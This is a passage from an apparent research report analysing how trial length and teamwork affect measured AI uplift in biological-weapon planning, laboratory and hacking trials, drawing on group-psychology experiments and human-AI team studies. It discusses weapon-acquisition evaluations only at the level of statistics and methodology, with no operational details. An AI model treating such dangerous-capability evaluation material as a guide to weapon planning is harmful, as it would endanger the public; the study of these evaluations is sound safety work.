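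This allowance makes the comparison between the arms fairer, because AI can write long, detailed text in seconds and a plan might otherwise score higher just for being longer. But it makes up only for the time people would have spent writing. With weeks to work, they would also look for missing steps, check facts and abandon approaches that weren't working. An expert can't tell from a six-hour plan whether its writer would have found a missing step the next day or never. Lowering the score for the omission treats the step as one the writer would never have found.

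The allowance also depends on a guess about whether the writer of a brief bullet point understood the step or copied it from a website. More time could narrow the gap between the arms if people without AI found their missing steps by searching for longer, or widen it if people with AI used the time to get better advice. Adjusting the grades can't show which would happen, because both arms stopped after six hours.

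### A second attempt at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. The task took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

On the first attempt, one of the five people without AI and three of the five with it completed the task. After two attempts, three people without AI and four with it had done so. The risk ratio therefore fell from 3.0 to 1.3, and the difference fell from 40 percentage points to 20. A chemical test then confirmed the intended product for two people without AI and three with it.

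The control arm caught up with more time, as in the one-step case, but ten people are too few to establish a pattern. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur in about 26% of such trials on the first attempt and 50% after both attempts. The extra time also came with help from experts, who assisted people when they got stuck and gave them brief guidance before a second attempt. Four people without AI had failed the first time, compared with two with it, so more people in the control arm could benefit from that guidance.

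Most of the difficulty came on the second day. All five people with AI got through the first day, but only three got through the second. Without AI, four people got through the first day and only one got through the second. Everyone who reached the third day finished. AI didn't always save time, because some participants found its answers too detailed and lost time reading them.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy to show much about AI, although they acknowledged that the experts' help made it easier. They suggested that future trials add obstacles for the control group, such as limited time. A tight deadline can make a difference between the groups easier to see if the control group runs short of time while people with AI can still finish. But the size of that difference would depend on the deadline the researchers chose, and a patient attacker might not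 have a deadline.

### Anthropic's planning and laboratory trials

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to plan how they would acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic doesn't mention teams. Some participants had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards, which Anthropic used to measure the most the model could contribute. Biodefense experts gave much higher scores to participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, and those participants' plans had far fewer critical failures.

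Gupta and colleagues list the gains as 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which are ratios of grades, not success rates. Anthropic names "actor persistence" among the real-world factors that such trials leave out. Two days of planning can't show who would keep going through weeks of failed attempts, or whether AI would help them persist.

Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024 and found no evidence of uplift. Everybody did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. The procedures were fairly basic, so AI had little room to improve the results. The trial needed harder tasks rather than more time, whereas Active Site's participants may have needed longer to finish theirs.

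In 2026, Anthropic ran two more uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. In its *System Card* (2026), the company concluded that the overall risk of a catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons remained "very low but not negligible". That conclusion reflects the company's protections as well as the model's abilities, so it isn't an upper bound on what people could achieve with the model if those protections failed.

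### Why the results don't form a curve

The table puts the trials in order of the time they allowed.

| Trial | Time allowed | What the researchers measured | Gain with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 to 13 hours | Accuracy on computer-based problems | About 3.4 times |
| Gupta and colleagues | Six hours, plus four for one group | Expert scores for attack plans | Material uplift for one of four weapon types |
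| Anthropic, planning | Up to two days | Expert scores for plans | 2.53 times (Opus 4) and 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | About three days, with a second attempt | Completion of a laboratory task | 3.0 times at first, then 1.3 times |
| Hong and colleagues | 156 hours over eight weeks | Completion of three laboratory tasks | 0.79 times, or an estimated 1.42 times on a typical task |

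Gains were largest in the shorter trials and smallest in the longest one. This pattern doesn't establish that AI gives people an early advantage that disappears with time. In the one-step case, the ratio falls because the control arm catches up, but 93% of Active Site's control arm never finished the core tasks.

The type of task is a more likely reason. The trials by Zhang and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, like Anthropic's planning trials, asked for answers, code or plans, all of which a language model can write itself. The trial by Hong and colleagues required physical results that participants had to produce with their own hands. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A two-hour laboratory trial might have found as little uplift as the eight-week one, and an eight-week planning trial might have found a lot.

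The trials also used different models and participants. Los Alamos used o1, while Active Site's participants could choose among newer models from three companies and received GPT-5 on day 28 of 39. They had more practice and a better model in the last weeks than in the first, so any improvement in results during the trial would not show the effect of time alone. Half of Active Site's participants studied biology or a related science, while most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology.

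Amazon's and Anthropic's biological planning trials are the closest match. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues gave 139 people six hours for a first plan and found less uplift in biology than for any other weapon type. Anthropic's trial gave 8 to 10 people in each condition up to two days, and scores were 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it. The extra time could explain the difference, but so could the model, the missing safeguards, the scoring system or chance.

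Comparisons within a single trial avoid most of these problems, but their results differ. The gap between the arms widened over a few hours in most of Zhang and colleagues' task sets, but it narrowed between the first and second attempts in the Los Alamos trial. Active Site's trial was the only one in the table that followed people on the same tasks for weeks, and it ended while most participants were still trying.

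## How groups solve problems compared with people working alone

The trials described so far mostly tested people working alone, so their results don't show what a team would have achieved. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since at least the 1930s, in experiments that didn't involve AI. These experiments show roughly how much adding people raises the success rate, and when it hardly helps.

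A group of three people gets three tries at a problem, so it can beat an individual even if its members never help each other. To account for this, researchers usually compare a real group with a nominal group, which is the same number of people working separately with their results pooled afterwards.

### The chance that at least one member succeeds

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, proposed a baseline in which a group solves a problem whenever at least one of its members could have solved it alone. If each person succeeds with probability p, all n members fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the group succeeds with probability P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The formula suits "eureka" problems, where everyone recognizes a correct solution as soon as someone proposes it.

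In an invented example, 6% of people succeed at a task alone without AI and 10% succeed with it. For groups of five, the formula gives 26.6% without AI and 41.0% with it. The risk difference grows from 4 points to 14, while the risk ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.54.

| Who attempts the task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 6.0% | 10.0% | 4 | 1.67 |
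| Three people | 16.9% | 27.1% | 10 | 1.60 |
| Five people | 26.6% | 41.0% | 14 | 1.54 |
| Twelve people | 52.4% | 71.8% | 19 | 1.37 |
| Fifty people | 95.5% | 99.5% | 4 | 1.04 |
| Five people, task in two stages | 56.9% | 72.3% | 15 | 1.27 |

The ratio falls because extra people help both arms, so a more capable team can show a smaller uplift. Twelve people without AI are far more likely to succeed than one person with it, but AI raises the group's chances by a smaller proportion.

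On a very hard task, the ratio of success rates with and without AI is almost the same for groups as for individuals. If 1% of people succeed alone without AI and 2% with it, groups of five succeed 4.9% and 9.6% of the time, a ratio of 1.96. A solo trial would therefore give nearly the right ratio for a team, but it would underestimate the difference by a factor of nearly five, at 1 percentage point instead of 4.7.

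The last row of the table is based on Lorge and Solomon's second model, in which a problem has stages and different members can solve different ones. If a task has two equally hard, independent stages and 6% of people can complete both, about 24% can complete each one. A group of five then has a 75% chance of including someone who can complete each stage, and a 57% chance of completing both. That is more than twice the group's chance if one member had to solve the whole task.

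Lorge and Solomon tested both models on an experiment Marjorie Shaw published in 1932. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 individuals and five groups of four. On a puzzle about ferrying three couples across a river, 3 of the 21 individuals and 3 of the 5 groups succeeded. The simple formula predicts that 46% of groups would succeed, compared with the 60% Shaw observed. The pooling model predicts 61% if 15% of people could solve the whole puzzle, another 15% only the first half and another 15% only the second half. Lorge and Solomon chose those percentages to fit the result, so the match shows only that pooling could explain the groups' success rate.

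On another puzzle, none of the individuals succeeded but three of the five groups did, which the simple formula can't explain. Five groups is a very small sample, though, and their results varied widely, with two groups solving all three puzzles and two solving none.

### When members fail together

The formula holds only if the members' chances are independent, meaning that knowing one person failed doesn't help predict whether the others will. People who trained together may have the same knowledge gaps, and an error in shared instructions can stop everyone. Five people who consult the same AI model might also all get the same wrong answer.

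In the invented example, five people who always succeed or fail together have the same 6% chance as one person. If their successes never overlap, because each can deal with situations that defeat the others, the group's chance is five times 6%, or 30%. The formula, which assumes independence, gives 26.6%. Because this is close to the top of the range, the formula is more likely to overstate the gain from pooling on a single-stage task than to understate it.

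Lorge and Solomon also left out the possibility that "an unable majority" would keep an able minority from solving the problem, for example by failing to adopt a member's correct answer.

### Process loss and types of task

The psychologist Ivan Steiner studied process loss, the gap between what a group's members could achieve together and what the group does achieve. Some of it comes from poor coordination and some from people making less effort.

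How much a group can achieve also depends on how its members' contributions combine. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) explains three task types from Steiner's 1972 classification. On an additive task, such as pulling a rope, everybody's contribution counts towards the total. On a disjunctive task, only the best contribution counts, as when one correct answer is enough. On a conjunctive task, only the worst contribution counts, as when a group of hikers can go no faster than its slowest member. Steiner also distinguished divisible tasks, which people can split into parts, from unitary tasks, which they can't.

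Lorge and Solomon's formula describes a disjunctive task, where the group succeeds if any member does. On a conjunctive task, where every member must succeed, adding people lowers the chance of success and can raise the uplift. Suppose each person independently does their part correctly 90% of the time without AI and 95% of the time with it. A team of five then succeeds 59% of the time without AI and 77% with it, so AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.31, compared with 1.06 for one person. Keeping a plan secret is also a conjunctive task, since one careless member can expose the whole team.

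The type of task also affects how hard people work in groups. In experiments by Kerr and Bruun that Diehl and Stroebe describe, less able people worked less hard than more able people when only the best score counted, and the reverse was true when only the worst score counted. In both cases, the people who worked less hard were those whose effort seemed unlikely to change the result.

### Ideas lost while waiting to speak

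Brainstorming experiments give the clearest evidence of process loss. Diehl and Stroebe list 22 earlier experiments that compared real groups with nominal groups, whose members work separately and have their ideas pooled afterward. In 18 of them, the nominal groups produced more ideas after the researchers removed duplicates. The other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

In the first of their own experiments, Diehl and Stroebe gave groups of four students 15 minutes to think of ideas. When the students expected an individual assessment, real groups produced an average of 32 ideas and nominal groups 84. The real groups had 3 good ideas and the nominal groups 13.

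In Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment, real groups produced about 56 ideas and nominal groups 106. The researchers put other students in separate rooms, with lights that showed when another group member was talking, and told them to speak only when nobody else was. These groups produced 38 ideas if they could hear each other and 46 if they couldn't. Groups told to ignore the lights and talk whenever they liked produced 103. Each condition had only three groups of four, but among the students in separate rooms, the totals were much lower in both conditions where they had to wait to speak.

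Waiting to speak therefore seems to cause most of the loss. Fear of criticism can't be the main reason, because people who had to wait produced few ideas even when nobody in their group could hear them. A shortage of time doesn't explain it either, since talk filled only 73% of the session in the real groups. Losses of this kind depend on how people work together, so they are weak evidence about a team whose members mostly work separately and occasionally meet to compare results.

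### Facts that only one member knows

A group with complementary knowledge can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, but only if they tell each other what they know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member had read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate.

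In another 38 groups, each member read only two of the best candidate's eight good points but all of that candidate's bad ones. Together, the four members had all the information. Only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate. About 23% of their members preferred that candidate before the discussion and 19% afterwards, so talking didn't correct the false impression. People mostly remembered and repeated facts that supported the candidate they already preferred, many of which everybody had read.

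Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same habit in groups of three choosing which of two professors to nominate for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts known to just one member.

These groups' task was hard because the researchers had distributed the facts so that the right choice wasn't obvious to anyone at the start. Stasser and Titus's students also had no way to prove who was the best candidate. Groups may also do better when their members know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. When each member had clues that the others lacked, groups that included people who knew each other were the most likely to name the right suspect. When everybody had the same clues,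 groups of strangers did best. A trial that puts strangers together for a day could therefore underestimate what a team could do after working together for months.

### Groups that beat their best member

On problems with checkable answers, groups sometimes do better than Lorge and Solomon's simple formula predicts. In a 2006 experiment by Laughlin and colleagues, participants had to work out which letter stood for which number by proposing equations. Groups of three, four and five did better than the best of the same number of individuals. The groups solved the problems faster and used more sophisticated equations, according to the British magazine The Psychologist. Groups of four and five did no better than groups of three, although pooling independent attempts should have given the larger groups an advantage.

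Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, found a similar pattern with puzzles in which letters replace the digits of a sum. Groups of three beat pairs and people working alone, and also beat the best of three people working separately. Group members can catch each other's mistakes and build on each other's half-finished ideas, which people working separately cannot do.

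More time may help groups do as well as the best individual. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* describes two experiments in which people had to find a hidden rule from examples. In the first, groups of four found the correct rule about as often as the second-best of four individuals. In the second, which allowed more time, groups matched the best individual. The amount of evidence people received also differed between the experiments, so time may not be the only reason for the improvement.

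### Whether harder problems favor groups

*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) compared 196 groups of three with 234 individuals. Participants had up to ten minutes to assign students to rooms, meeting the students' preferences as well as possible while obeying rules about who could live near whom. The problems had five levels of complexity. Group members worked online, could message each other and could move different students at the same time.

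At every level of complexity, groups scored higher than a randomly chosen individual but slightly lower than the best of three individuals. The researchers picked the best individual by scores in an earlier round. Groups were less efficient than the best individuals on the simplest problems but more efficient on the most complex ones, where efficiency is the score divided by the time taken.

Timestamps on every move showed why. On complex problems, groups found their best solution sooner than even the fastest individuals, but then lost time trying alternatives and agreeing on when to stop. This delay was about the same for easy and hard problems. In 14% of cases, groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the best individuals. If reaching agreement takes a roughly fixed amount of time, the delay matters less in longer projects, so a trial of a few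 hours would make teams look worse than a trial of several weeks would.

Other researchers have found the opposite effect of complexity. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave the same kind of room problem to 85 people, who could speak to each other when they worked in groups. Groups scored higher than individuals on simple problems and lower on complex ones. The researchers had planned to test 152 people, and only seven groups attempted each type of problem. Their complex problems had eight students and eight rules, while those of Almaatouq and colleagues had up to 18 of each. *How Do You Search for the Best Alternative?* also reports that groups did better on simpler problems and people searching separately did better on more complex ones.

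The largest recent experiment, described in *The Task Space*, helps to explain the disagreement. In it, 1,231 people attempted 20 tasks at three levels of complexity, alone or in groups of three or six. More complexity increased the groups' advantage on the room problem but reduced it on a game of fast reactions, so complexity alone is a poor guide to whether a group will help.

Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 of the 20 tasks, but they beat the best member of a nominal group on only 5. Depending on the task and conditions, their results ranged from three times worse than the best individual's to 60% better. The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether a task had an answer that people could show to be correct. Groups also tended to gain when the task called for creative ideas or when they could divide up the work, and to lose when nobody could be sure whether a solution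 would succeed. They did very well at unscrambling words and badly at a moral dilemma. These features occurred together in the tasks, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one.

The groups' success on creative tasks does not necessarily contradict Diehl and Stroebe, because the comparison was different. On one task, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best single member of a nominal group, but three people working separately could together produce more than that. A group's apparent advantage therefore depends on whether researchers compare it with one strong individual or with its members' combined output when working alone. *Collaborative Problem Solving in Mixed Reality* (2024) used the second, stricter comparison for the analysis of three-dimensional graphs and found that working together was no better than the same number of people working independently.

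Some researchers have looked for a general ability that makes a group good at many kinds of task, much as general intelligence does for a person. Woolley and colleagues reported evidence of this "collective intelligence" in 2010, after testing groups on a range of tasks. According to *The Task Space*, Graf-Drasch and colleagues later reviewed 21 studies and concluded that it appears only in well-structured tasks, which have either a verifiable answer or a set of options, and a reliable procedure for reaching a solution. If that is right, a team's performance on a well-structured practice exercise would be weak evidence of how it would handle an open-ended project.

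### What a team would change in an uplift trial

Groups gain most when they can divide the work, when members have different skills and when a right answer is easy to recognise. They gain little, and can do worse than their best member, when the work depends on judgment that nobody can check or when everybody knows the same things. Many tasks in uplift trials have some features that favour groups and some that do not. Team members can split up the steps and test whether a laboratory product is right or a program runs, but they find it much harder to judge the quality of a plan they wrote. Trials of planning teams, such as RAND's, may therefore be weak evidence of what teams would gain in hands-on work.

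Active Site's laboratory results give a rough idea of how much pooling alone could add. Working alone, only 6.6% of people without AI and 5.2% of people with it finished all three core tasks. A random team of three people from the same arm would count as successful if one member finished assembly and the same or another member finished production, which people could attempt only after finishing upkeep. Under the reasoning of Lorge and Solomon's two-stage model, the completion rates that Hong and colleagues reported imply that about 22% of these teams would succeed in either arm.

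Pooling would more than triple the success rate in both arms and leave almost no difference between them. The calculation uses only a few successes, so it isn't evidence that AI would be useless to real teams. It also gives each team three times the working hours of one person and leaves out anything members might gain or lose by working together. Even so, an upper bound for teams of three based on the 5.2% success rate of individuals with AI would be far too low.

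## What happens when teams work with AI

AI may help a team as much as it helps an individual, but if it mostly provides what a good teammate already provides, a solo trial will overstate how much a team gains from it. The trial will understate the gain if teams get more out of AI than individuals do. Finding out which is true requires an experiment that tests people alone and in teams, both with and without AI. Researchers have run such an experiment on ordinary office work. A few of the main trials of dangerous capabilities used teams, but none had this design.

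### AI as a substitute for a colleague

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, run in one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. Participants had to propose a solution to a real problem in their part of the business, such as a new product or package. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one person from research and development, as the company's early-stage teams usually do. Participants given the AI tool first had an hour of training with it.

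Experts scored each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing how it was produced. The table gives average quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI. A value of 0.37 means a score about 10% higher than that average.

| Who did the work | Solutions | Average quality | Share in the top 10% of all solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
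| Two people without AI | 115 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it, using half the working hours. Adding a colleague to a person with AI raised average quality by only 0.02 standard deviations. AI raised the quality of pairs' work by 0.15 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant (P = 0.24).

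AI seems to have provided some of what a colleague would. Without AI, research staff working alone leaned towards technical solutions and commercial staff towards market-oriented ones. With AI, that difference disappeared, so each person covered some of what a colleague from the other department would have. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that about 40% of AI's benefit to people working alone came from help that pairs could also use. They link the other 60% to AI substituting for part of a teammate's role. They call this split indicative because individuals and pairs also used AI differently.

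Working with an AI may also take less coordination than working with a person. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment by Ju and Aral in which participants designed advertisements with either another person or an AI. People paired with an AI sent 23% fewer social messages than people paired with each other, and produced 60% to 73% more ads.

The pairs with AI at Procter & Gamble did stand out for producing the largest share of top solutions, at 15.0%. But if each person with AI has a 7.7% chance of producing a top solution, Lorge and Solomon's formula gives two people working separately a 14.8% chance that at least one of them will. The pairs therefore did about as well as two people working separately would, as long as somebody could pick out the better of the two solutions.

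Picking the best idea may be hard. Participants wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. Those with AI chose their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time.

The experiment lasted a day and mostly paired people who didn't know each other. Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that it left out long-running coordination problems and repeated rework, which would take up much of a project lasting months. They also think the gains could be larger for people with more practice using AI.

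### Measuring the interaction

The interaction between AI and teamwork is the uplift for teams minus the uplift for individuals. If T is a team's result, S is a solo result, and 1 and 0 stand for with and without AI, then:

interaction = (T₁ − T₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

An interaction of zero means AI adds as much to a team's result as to an individual's. A negative interaction means AI adds less to a team's result, as it would if it substituted for teammates. A positive interaction means AI adds more to a team's result.

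At Procter & Gamble, AI raised average quality by 0.14 for pairs (0.39 − 0.25) and by 0.37 for individuals, an interaction of −0.23. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.55 to 0.10. So AI probably helped pairs less than individuals, but the data are also consistent with AI helping both equally.

The interaction has the opposite sign for the share of solutions in the top tenth. AI raised that share by 5.5 percentage points for pairs and 1.9 points for individuals, a difference of 3.6 points. This estimate is even less certain, with an interval of roughly −6 to 14 points, because only about 50 of the 550 solutions ranked that high.

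The benefit of combining AI with a teammate may also depend on experience. Among people who rarely worked on new products, having a teammate raised average quality by 0.02 standard deviations, AI raised it by 0.32, and the two together raised it by 0.33. The interaction was close to zero because a teammate added almost nothing that AI could replace. Among people who regularly developed products, the figures were 0.31, 0.43 and 0.40, an interaction of about −0.35. Both interaction estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed. If they did, AI would substitute more for an experienced colleague than for a fellow novice.

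The sign of the interaction can also depend on whether researchers measure uplift as a difference or a ratio. In the earlier invented example, where groups of five pool independent attempts, AI raises a group's success rate by about 10 percentage points more than an individual's, which is a positive interaction. But the risk ratio is smaller for groups, which looks like a negative interaction. Because the group members in this example never work together, a positive interaction in percentage points is weak evidence of collaboration unless it exceeds what pooling would produce.

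An upper bound requires an estimate of T₁, what a team achieves with AI. T₁ equals the solo result without AI, plus the solo gain from AI, plus the gain from teamwork, plus the interaction. A solo trial can measure the first two terms, and an experiment on teams without AI can add the third. At Procter & Gamble, adding these three terms and assuming an interaction of zero would have predicted an average of 0.62 for pairs with AI, well above the actual 0.39. The same method would have predicted that 11.4% of their solutions would rank in the top tenth, below the actual 15.0%. This underestimate is more worrying than the first error for a safety decision, which depends more on the best attempts than on the average.

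### How teams use the AI

Teams that have the same model for the same length of time can get very different results. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 teams of three a 40-minute product design task. The teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 minutes to select and develop the best ones, and 10 minutes to review their work. The researchers randomly assigned them to have AI during the search, during selection, throughout, or not at all. A fifth group had it during the search, with a warning against relying on it too much.

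Teams that had AI during the search scored 0.83 standard deviations higher for creativity than teams without AI. Teams that had it during selection showed no detectable gain, although they asked it a similar number of questions. Having it throughout was no better than having it only during the search.

The researchers' logs help explain the difference. Teams with early access had about 20 ideas at the end of the search and cut them down to fewer than three proposals. Teams with late access and teams without AI each had about 4 ideas at that point. The late-access teams then used 29% of their questions to ask for new ideas, when little time was left to compare them. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals were no better on average.

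Some of the late suggestions went into the final submission without appearing in the team's chat. The AI answered only the member who asked, so the other members didn't know what it had said. Its answers were much like the unshared information that Stasser and Titus's groups failed to discuss.

The results of uplift trials could also depend on when participants use AI. In Amazon's trial, one group planned without AI and used it only to revise, which may have limited how much AI could help. But the people in that group worked alone and had four hours, so they are only roughly comparable to teams that had 15 minutes. A real team could use AI from the start, so trials that give early access are a better guide to what such a team could gain.

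More AI access doesn't necessarily help a team. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes a 2024 experiment in which teams whose members each had their own AI did no better than teams that shared one.

Rules for using AI together can even do harm. In the experiment in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration*, far fewer pairs reached the quality threshold when they had to follow a structured method. All 388 participants worked for the clothing retailer Gap and had Microsoft's Copilot. The method required partners to talk through their plan on a call and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Of the 165 people the researchers classified, 77 couldn't get on a call with their partner, 51 met but didn't use Copilot together, and only 37 followed the method. The poor results may therefore be due more to failed calls than to planning with AI. Time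 of day could also have affected the results, because all the pairs using the method worked in the afternoon and all the others worked in the morning.

Problems like these might fade as a team gets used to working with AI. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) put an AI teammate into the online chats of 17 student teams once a week for five weeks. In some teams the AI challenged quick agreement, and in others it encouraged quieter members to contribute. Students with the encouraging AI rated their collaboration lower than the other students did at first, but higher by the end. A single-session experiment would therefore have favored the challenging AI. However, the ratings were students' opinions of about ten minutes of chat a week, and the researchers didn't compare these teams with teams that had no AI.

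People and AI together also don't always do better than AI alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a large meta-analysis, found that people with AI did better than people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In biology, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI often scored below the models they were using. A team in a trial may therefore achieve less with AI than it could by leaving more of the work to the model.

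### Teams in biological planning trials

RAND's trial is now mostly of historical interest because it used models from the summer of 2023. Its main comparison covered 12 of the 15 teams, of which four had only the internet and eight also had one of two language models. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each of the 12 teams include a strategist, someone with a background in biology and someone with experience using language models.

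Plans from teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower on the nine-point scale, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.64). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to 0.8 points. The trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, although all 12 plans were poor and none scored above 5.2.

One possible reason for the result is that the teams already included people with the knowledge the models could provide. One team said its model saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the published literature. Another possible reason is that the models were of little use to anyone. One of the two refused many detailed questions, and the other gave its answers in small pieces that teams had to check. The trial didn't include people working alone on the same scenarios, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

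The three remaining teams show how much the choice of members can matter. Two had practical experience relevant to planning an operation but little knowledge of biology or AI, and one had expert users of language models. All three worked on the same scenario. Among the teams that used the same model for that scenario, the one with practical experience scored 1.25, the mixed team 3.24 and the AI experts 5.24.

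That is a spread of four points, compared with an average difference of 0.22 between teams with and without AI. Walsh concluded that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a language model. The top score is somewhat less reliable because only four experts graded that plan, and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues credited the team's success in biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers, not to its skill with AI. Since none of these three teams had a counterpart without AI, their scores can't be used to measure uplift.

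Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes an exercise in which six two-person teams had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team had a biologist with a PhD and an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, two of them world-leading experts in closely related subjects, and the other three were general microbiologists. All six teams used Claude Mythos 5, and independent experts graded their strategies.

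Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. With six teams, chance could plausibly explain the result. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would still take the top two places in one out of five such exercises. The result is weak evidence that generalists did better, but it makes a large advantage for the specialists less likely. It is harder to tell whether AI removed that advantage, because no teams did the exercise without it.

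The claim that AI compressed months of work into two days comes from the graders' estimates of how long the teams' strategies would have taken to produce without AI. These estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5, or 580 hours at eight hours a day. Each team spent 16 hours, or 32 person-hours counting both members. By these estimates, AI made the work about 18 times faster if the graders meant one person's time, and about 36 times faster if they meant a team's.

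Nobody checked these estimates by doing the work without AI. A long, detailed document may also seem to contain more work than it does. Reviewers in Anthropic's other tests found that the model tended to produce overcomplicated designs and overoptimistic plans, and Anthropic couldn't test whether the designs would work. The company gives less weight to impressive results from short exercises because AI often does worse in real use than on well-defined tests.

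If this exercise had included a control arm and the graders were even roughly right, the teams without AI would have had about 3% of the time they needed. Nearly all of them would have failed, so the measured gain would have been enormous. Researchers would have to let these teams work for months to learn whether they could eventually match the teams with AI.

Anthropic considered this exercise its strongest single piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. The company concluded that the model fell short of that threshold but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially raise their chances of success.

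The same system card reports a trial with five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario and reported moderate to high uplift on most steps. These ratings were the teams' own impressions, and the card mentions no teams without AI for comparison. Reviewers who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one.

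All five teams also chose the same general class of agent. This may be because they asked the same model, in which case they might also share its mistakes, or just because that class was the most obvious choice.

### A hacking contest with AI and human teams

The largest set of results from teams with and without AI comes from NeuroGrid, a 72-hour online hacking contest run in November 2025 by Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training. According to the company's March 2026 briefing for security managers, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams without attempted at least one of the 36 challenges. People supervised the agents and could step in.

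Of the teams with AI, 73.3% solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others, a ratio of 1.6. The briefing's headline figure of 3.2 is the average of 36 ratios, one for each challenge, so a challenge that hardly anyone solved counts as much as one that hundreds of teams solved. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and the others 16%. Including the teams that solved none lowers these figures to about 20% and 7%, a ratio of 2.7.

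None of these ratios measures uplift as a randomized trial does, because teams chose whether to enter with AI. Those that did may have been more skilled, more motivated, or able to spend more on computing. The briefing doesn't give team sizes, so it can't show whether AI helped large teams more than small ones. There was also no separate contest for individuals.

AI's relative advantage was smaller among stronger teams. Hack The Box puts the ratio at 3.2 for all teams, 2.84 for the top quarter, 2.3 for the top tenth and 1.69 for the top twentieth. This fits the idea that AI mainly replaces skills that good teams already have, but the ratio can fall even when the difference in success rates grows. For example, raising a weak team's success rate from 10% to 32% would give a ratio of 3.2 and a gain of 22 points, while raising a strong team's rate from 50% to 84.5% would give a ratio of only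 1.69 but a gain of 34.5 points. Also, if Hack The Box ranked teams with and without AI separately, the top twentieth includes only six teams with AI.

The best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best team with AI solved 32. This is weak evidence for the briefing's claim that human creativity still has an edge, because the best of 958 human teams will usually be further above average than the best of 120 teams with AI. The comparison is also a year old, and AI agents have become much better at hacking since then.

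Reports of the contest differ on whether teams with AI were faster. Hack The Box says that, among all the teams that solved challenges, those with AI were 1.4 times faster. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. The briefing uses median solving times, which a few very slow teams hardly affect, so the reports might differ because one uses medians and the other averages. Both report that the best teams with AI were several times faster than the best human teams. But solving times exclude teams that failed, and more of the human teams failed.

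### Which studies can estimate the interaction

Estimating how teamwork changes the effect of AI requires results for individuals and teams, each with and without AI, on the same task and with the same model. The table shows which of these four combinations each study included.

| Study | Solo, no AI | Solo, with AI | Team, no AI | Team, with AI | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The interaction, for pairs over one day |
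| Huang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Uplift for teams |
| Mouton and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | Uplift for teams, very imprecisely |
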